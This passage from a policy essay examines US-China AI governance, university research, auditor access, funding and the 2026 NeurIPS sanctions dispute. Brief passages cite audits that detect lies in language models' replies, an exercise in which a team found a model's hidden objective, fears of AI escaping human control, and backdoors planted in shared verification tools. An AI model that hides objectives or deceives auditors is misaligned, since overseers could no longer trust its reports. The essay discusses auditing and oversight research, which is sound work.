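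Governments also disagree about who should decide. A system with one vote for each country gives more weight to small states, while a deal between the United States and China gives more weight to states that can build frontier models. Research might show that one arrangement works faster or produces fewer errors, but it can't establish whether a country that faces the risks without building any of the systems deserves an equal say.

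Most real disputes combine facts, interests and values:

| Dispute | A question that research could answer | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Release of open-weight models | Can a skilled user remove the safeguards, and at what cost? | Chinese companies' market share; other countries' wish for independence from foreign suppliers |
| Human control of military AI | How often do officers approve a machine's advice without checking it? | Each side's wish to act first; whether a machine may ever decide to kill |
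| The UN's role | Do the panel's forecasts and findings prove accurate? | American companies' freedom to act; whether countries should have equal votes |

Negotiators would benefit from separating these questions even where they cannot answer all of them. A government may prefer to say the evidence on open-weight models is weak rather than admit that it wants to protect its exporters. An if-then protocol would help other governments find out whether the evidence was really the obstacle.

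### Whether shared fears outweigh rivalry

Many supporters of an agreement argue that the United States and China at least share a fear of terrorists using AI and of systems that escape human control. Both governments express these fears in their own documents. China's 2023 initiative calls on countries to prevent terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and the American action plan warns of malicious actors making pathogens. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48 (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

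The opposing view is that governments give up nothing by making such statements, and that rivalry decides what they do. The timing of the chip rule supports this view, as does the fact that neither country joined the September call or signed the Paris declaration on the day others did. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

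The fear of losing control of AI seems to have grown since 2024, when Chinese delegates called it academic. Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face gave both governments more concrete reasons to worry, much as Haas's theory would predict after a crisis. Rivalry probably does not override every other concern, since the two governments agreed on an incident channel and Xi repeated his call for cooperation on the day the new chip rule took effect.

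The fear of terrorism is older and less controversial, but it may support a narrower agreement than its advocates expect. A safeguard that stops terrorists from finding software flaws could also hinder a state's own hackers if it applied to every copy of the model, so both governments would probably want exceptions for their intelligence agencies. Each would then worry about what the other's agencies were doing, and attackers who work for a state can pose as criminals.

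The two countries have common ground, but so far it has supported only measures that weaken neither country's competitive position. These include talks, warnings and shared testing methods, but not a cap on training. An alert channel is a borderline case, because a useful warning may reveal what a country's most advanced models can do. When either government first uses the channel to report a serious failure by one of its own companies, before the other government has discovered it, that will be better evidence of common ground than another joint statement.

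## What universities can contribute and what limits them

University researchers usually have less at stake in the result of an AI test than companies or governments do, and they build careers on publishing their methods. This makes them a promising source of evidence that rival governments could share. But they depend on companies for access to the best models, on a few funders for money, and on their own governments for permission to work with foreign colleagues.

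### Work that suits universities

Academics can gain recognition for showing that someone else's result was wrong, whereas a company gains little from repeating a competitor's safety test. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists a separate call for work on reproducibility, alongside calls for evaluations and for position papers. Open-weight models make replication practical. For example, universities in Beijing and Boston could both repeat the American test of DeepSeek's models.

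Universities can also develop standards of measurement. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but Bommasani points out that researchers have not agreed what the state of the art is. They also disagree about limits based on training computation. Some defend them, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and still others would use them only alongside other measures. Academics could establish which tests measure what they are meant to measure, and how much those tests cost.

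Universities could also train evaluators in countries that have no testing institute. They could teach them with open-weight models and free software such as Inspect, from Britain's institute, or Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Students could then test safeguards in their own languages. This would address a complaint in the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper written with the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). One person consulted for it said that tests built around English and wealthy countries "systematically under-measure risks elsewhere".

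### Access to closed models

Access to the most capable models has improved mainly for national institutes and a few approved evaluators, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Some governments are starting to require developers to provide access, but only to regulators and the evaluators they designate. Everyone else relies on access that a developer can withdraw, which gives researchers a reason to avoid offending the company they are studying.

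Even invited investigators face tight restrictions. The METR and Redwood researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Goyal and his co-authors at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford tried to measure how much access matters. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks and varied how much of the audited model's internals the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

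| Auditing job | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detect whether a developer has passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers, especially the early ones |
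| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from the other resources |

These results suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over access. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internal activity could offer more queries instead, which would work well for the first job but badly for the second. The second job is the closest of the three to a treaty inspector's problem, and more queries would work badly there because a state could give inspectors answers that its model never produced.

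However, most of the audited models were tiny compared with frontier systems. The results are also only a minimum for what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues cite further evidence from an auditing exercise in which one team, given a language model's weights and training data, found a hidden objective that a team with only ordinary access missed.

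The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a series of access levels to fill this gap. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger, but it takes up the developer's staff time and creates a small risk of leaks. Methods that let outsiders run tests without copying the model could reduce that risk.

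Researchers also need legal protection, because testing a model's safeguards can break a company's terms of use. The company could then sue them or close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal "safe harbours" against both for people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Companies could promise similar protection in their contracts before any law required it, but they could also withdraw it by rewriting those contracts. One attempt to secure legal protection failed in 2024, when the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks.

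### Computing power, money and time

Industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and a university produced one, according to figures the Paris Peace Forum cites. Academics can study frontier models without building them, but thorough testing is also expensive. In AISI's simulated networks, the best models were still improving at 100 million tokens per run. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each run would cost $1,000. Ten runs would cost $10,000 and leave the success rate very uncertain. The 100 runs needed for a reasonably precise estimate would cost $100,000 for one model on one test. A university that uses shorter runs to save money may underestimate what the model can do.

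Several governments now give academics free computing time. The United States has done so through a pilot for a national AI research resource. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 AI chips and would need about a year and a half for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, at the chip speed assumed in the earlier verification example. It is more than adequate for studying many open-weight models, but computing time does not give researchers access to closed ones. The Paris Peace Forum also says that few public systems are set up for realistic cyber tests.

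The Forum estimates that philanthropists spend about one dollar on AI safety and security research for every $400 that investors put into making AI more capable. This ratio is only a rough guide. The white paper puts philanthropic funding at about $200 million a year, which would imply investment of $80 billion, but it puts actual investment in the hundreds of billions. Investors would then be spending $1,000 or more for every philanthropic dollar. The comparison also leaves out safety spending by governments and AI companies.

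There appears to be no recent, reliable figure for the share of safety research that companies conduct or fund, but their money does reach independent researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which began with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. Companies also attract researchers with higher pay and better computers, and universities find it especially hard to keep people who understand both machine learning and cybersecurity.

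Philanthropic funding also creates dependence. The foundation now called Coefficient Giving had awarded about $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023, so its priorities influenced much of the field. Another funder, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, but it shut down when the exchange collapsed in 2022, and its grantees suddenly lost their support.

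Academic research is also slow. An American funder told the Forum that, at best, about five months pass between a call for proposals and payment. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will have doubled by the time the money arrives and grown about twelvefold by the end of a year-long study. Researchers can save some months by publishing before peer review, but their work is then checked less thoroughly. They can also look for better ways to calculate uncertainty or detect cheating, which may be useful for years, whereas a score for a particular model soon goes out of date.

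### Findings that stay secret

Governments classify some of the evidence that matters most to negotiators, which puts it out of academics' reach. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has assessed some models in classified settings. In June 2026 an executive order gave the National Security Agency a classified process for measuring frontier models' cyber capabilities, with findings to be shared only "as appropriate". Chinese academics, and American academics without a security clearance, cannot check such findings.

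Publishing everything could help attackers, so security researchers often report a flaw to the software's owner first and publish once the owner has fixed it. For AI tests, academics could publish the method and overall results while restricting access to the hazardous questions. Canada offers a partial model. Its research council and its signals-intelligence agency jointly fund AI security research, provided it is unclassified and publishable. This condition keeps the work open but probably steers it away from the most sensitive questions.

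### Research across borders

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author, but among those that did, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. The figures therefore do not show whether the collaboration continued despite the export controls and political tensions of the following years.

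Researchers who want to work with colleagues in a rival country must usually follow national guidance. They assess whether others could misuse the results, look for military links, and check partners against sanctions lists and equipment against export-control lists. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks consider the particular technology involved. A joint paper on detecting AI-generated images may go through the same procedure as one on drawing out a model's hacking skills.

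Visa restrictions and government agreements create further obstacles. In 2020 the United States barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering if they had ties to institutions it linked to China's military. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research. The United States has also imposed sanctions on hundreds of Chinese universities and companies and investigated a growing number of Chinese scientists at American universities, as reported in The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*.

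That boycott began after NeurIPS published new rules on 23 March 2026. The California-based foundation that runs the conference said US law prevented it from accepting papers from people who represented sanctioned institutions. It had previously dealt with such cases individually after accepting a paper, according to *Top AI conference refuses papers from sanctioned institutions*, a Chinese-language report in Taiwan's United Daily News. The new rule applied before submission, and The Standard named Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, among the excluded companies.

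Two days later the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting to or reviewing for NeurIPS. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference and said its programmes would not count papers from the 2026 conference as qualifying work. NeurIPS apologised the same day, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The conference blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, clarified the rule and welcomed papers from "all compliant institutions and individuals".

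The apology eased the dispute, but the foundation still has to obey the American sanctions law that caused it. Holding events abroad helps only with travel. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for December, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. A Chinese researcher who cannot get an American visa might be able to attend in Sydney, but sanctions rules apply to papers wherever they are presented.

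Scientists can also talk without writing papers together. In a "track two" dialogue, such as the March 2024 meeting in Beijing on AI red lines, people who hold no government office discuss problems that officials cannot or will not discuss. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that such meetings can make the subject less political, partly because scientists are more comfortable than politicians with admitting uncertainty. Participants can also explore an idea without committing their governments to it. Because they cannot commit their governments, a meeting leads to nothing unless someone takes its results to officials who are willing to listen, just as the 1986 seismic stations in Kazakhstan depended on Soviet permission.

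### What rivals can safely study together

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that takes part. It could make everyone's AI more capable, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival more than the country itself. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weaknesses of a power grid. And it could give a hostile partner a chance to sabotage shared tools. They then consider these risks in four fields of research:

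| Field | Why cooperation may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims a developer has already made, so they need not reveal new abilities | A partner could learn about secret hardware or hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practice | They put into writing what both sides already know | States could use them to favour their own companies |
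| Shared infrastructure | General testing software gives little away | A partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased content involve few secrets | Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge could expose sensitive information, and testing techniques could improve a rival's models |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier fields, without ruling out the others. Verification, they reason, only has to confirm or refute a claim, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on a certain dataset, while an evaluation might reveal capabilities the developer did not know about. Methods that get the best performance from a model in a test can also improve it in ordinary use. For example, asking models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

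The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest protecting AI verification tools differently, by developing them in public and paying anyone who finds a hidden flaw.

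Their ranking is persuasive for research but less so for putting that research to use. Two universities could build a power sensor or a network recorder and test attacks on it using ordinary chips, without learning any secrets. But once inspectors install the same device in a working data centre, the usual worries about intrusive inspections return. Protocols, by contrast, are safe to share because they contain little that is new, so rivals may find it easy to agree on a common incident form and still learn nothing about each other's models.

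All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might rank the risks differently. Chinese regulators' suspicion of tracking features in Nvidia's chips suggests they would worry more about sabotage in verification hardware. The analysis also deliberately excludes the benefits of each kind of cooperation. Joint evaluations carry more risk than shared protocols, but governments that want to know how dangerous a model is may still prefer them.

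### Should NeurIPS organise a scientific consensus?

Bommasani proposes three inexpensive trials of his idea that NeurIPS should work out what AI researchers agree on. A standing group would work year-round and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that survey expert opinion or explain why studies conflict. Organisers would also hold debates on disputed questions and survey participants before and after. They could start with the technical questions of which evaluations deserve trust and how to set the thresholds that determine which models a law covers.

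NeurIPS has the advantage of size, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024 compared with the UN panel's 40 members. Bommasani would borrow three practices from the IPCC: reasoned discussion instead of voting, standard terms for degrees of likelihood, and a public record of dissent, which the UN panel's report lacks.

He anticipates the objection that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on the subject and has often widened its scope. A more serious difficulty is that the conference depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which also has a large presence among its leaders and participants. He acknowledges this, but thinks NeurIPS could manage it the way it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. That seems optimistic, because the conference can't withdraw from its relationship with its sponsors the way a reviewer can withdraw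 from one paper.

The sanctions dispute, which arose after Bommasani made his proposal, is a stronger objection when the goal is an international agreement. Bommasani suggests that people who cannot travel could take part online, but this would not help researchers whom sanctions law excludes. A consensus that Chinese institutions had boycotted would have little influence on the Chinese government. NeurIPS could reduce the problem by agreeing on survey questions with the China Computer Federation, after which each body would poll its own members and publish the answers. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus, but here two separate polls with the same result would be more convincing to rival governments than a single poll run from California.

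The proposal is worth trying on narrow questions. A finding that most researchers in both countries distrust a particular cyber test would help negotiators choose another. NeurIPS is less suited to estimating the risk of catastrophe, because conference attendees, like survey respondents, are not a random sample of experts.

### The Paris Peace Forum's funding plan

The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA limit their proposals to research on how AI affects cyberattacks. They argue that this work is poorly covered because funders of AI safety rarely support cybersecurity, and cybersecurity programmes rarely cover frontier AI. Researchers told the two organisations that reviewers judged some projects too applied for research grants but too immature for grants for practical work.

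The white paper sets out three lines of work. Funders and researchers would first agree on a list of research priorities, with initial results due at the Forum's meeting in November 2026. They would then look for faster and more consistent ways to award grants. Finally, they would help countries other than the few that now dominate the field develop their own expertise.

There is a strong case for changing how funders choose projects. Research in other fields has found that proposals combining more disciplines succeed less often, and that reviewers of the same proposal agree on little beyond an overall verdict. The white paper describes several remedies that funders have tried elsewhere: reserving part of the budget for risky projects, treating strong disagreement among reviewers as a sign of promise, and drawing lots among proposals that pass a quality test, as the Volkswagen Foundation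 has done. None of these has become standard practice, and nobody appears to have tried them in AI-related cybersecurity.

The plan is weaker on the other obstacles it identifies. Faster grants do not help researchers who rely on a developer's goodwill for access to a model, and none of the three lines of work provides that access. The white paper also sets no budget and names no committed funder. Its account of researchers' problems comes from a consultation in ten countries, but the organisers do not state how many people took part, so it is hard to tell how common each complaint is. Funders could make the plan more useful by buying computing time together and negotiating access to models for all their grantees, which would give researchers more bargaining power than they have individually.

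### Whether academics are neutral

Governments have good reasons to doubt that academics are impartial. Chatham House favours dialogue between scientists but warns that some bring political bias to their work and that policymakers can co-opt experts, reinterpret their findings or blame them. Nationality can matter even without conscious bias, because a researcher who needs a visa, a security clearance or a state grant may avoid conclusions that would put it at risk. Funding can have the same effect, and the dispute over undisclosed company ties among advocates of evidence-based AI policy showed that it is not always visible.

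Researchers' prior views can also bias the research, and this is harder to detect. People who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely to choose AI safety as a career, and the foundations that pay them often share that belief. Researchers who expect AI to be an ordinary technology have less reason to enter the field. Its published work may therefore lean towards concern even if every researcher reports honestly. Company researchers may lean the other way, since their salaries give them a reason to play down the risk.

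Nobody can remove these influences, but several safeguards limit the damage. The IPCC requires its authors to declare conflicts of interest and puts their drafts through several rounds of outside review. Registering the main measure in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, stops researchers from switching later to one with a more striking result. Publishing data and code lets hostile readers look for errors. These safeguards protect better against biased answers than against a biased choice of questions, since a funder can influence a field by never paying for certain studies.

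Having opponents design a study together may be the safeguard against bias that rival states find most convincing. A Chinese and an American researcher, or a sceptic and someone alarmed by AI, would agree in advance on the method and on which results would change their minds. Neither would have to be neutral, because each would watch for the other's bias. They would still share some blind spots, and both governments would have to let them publish results that either government disliked.
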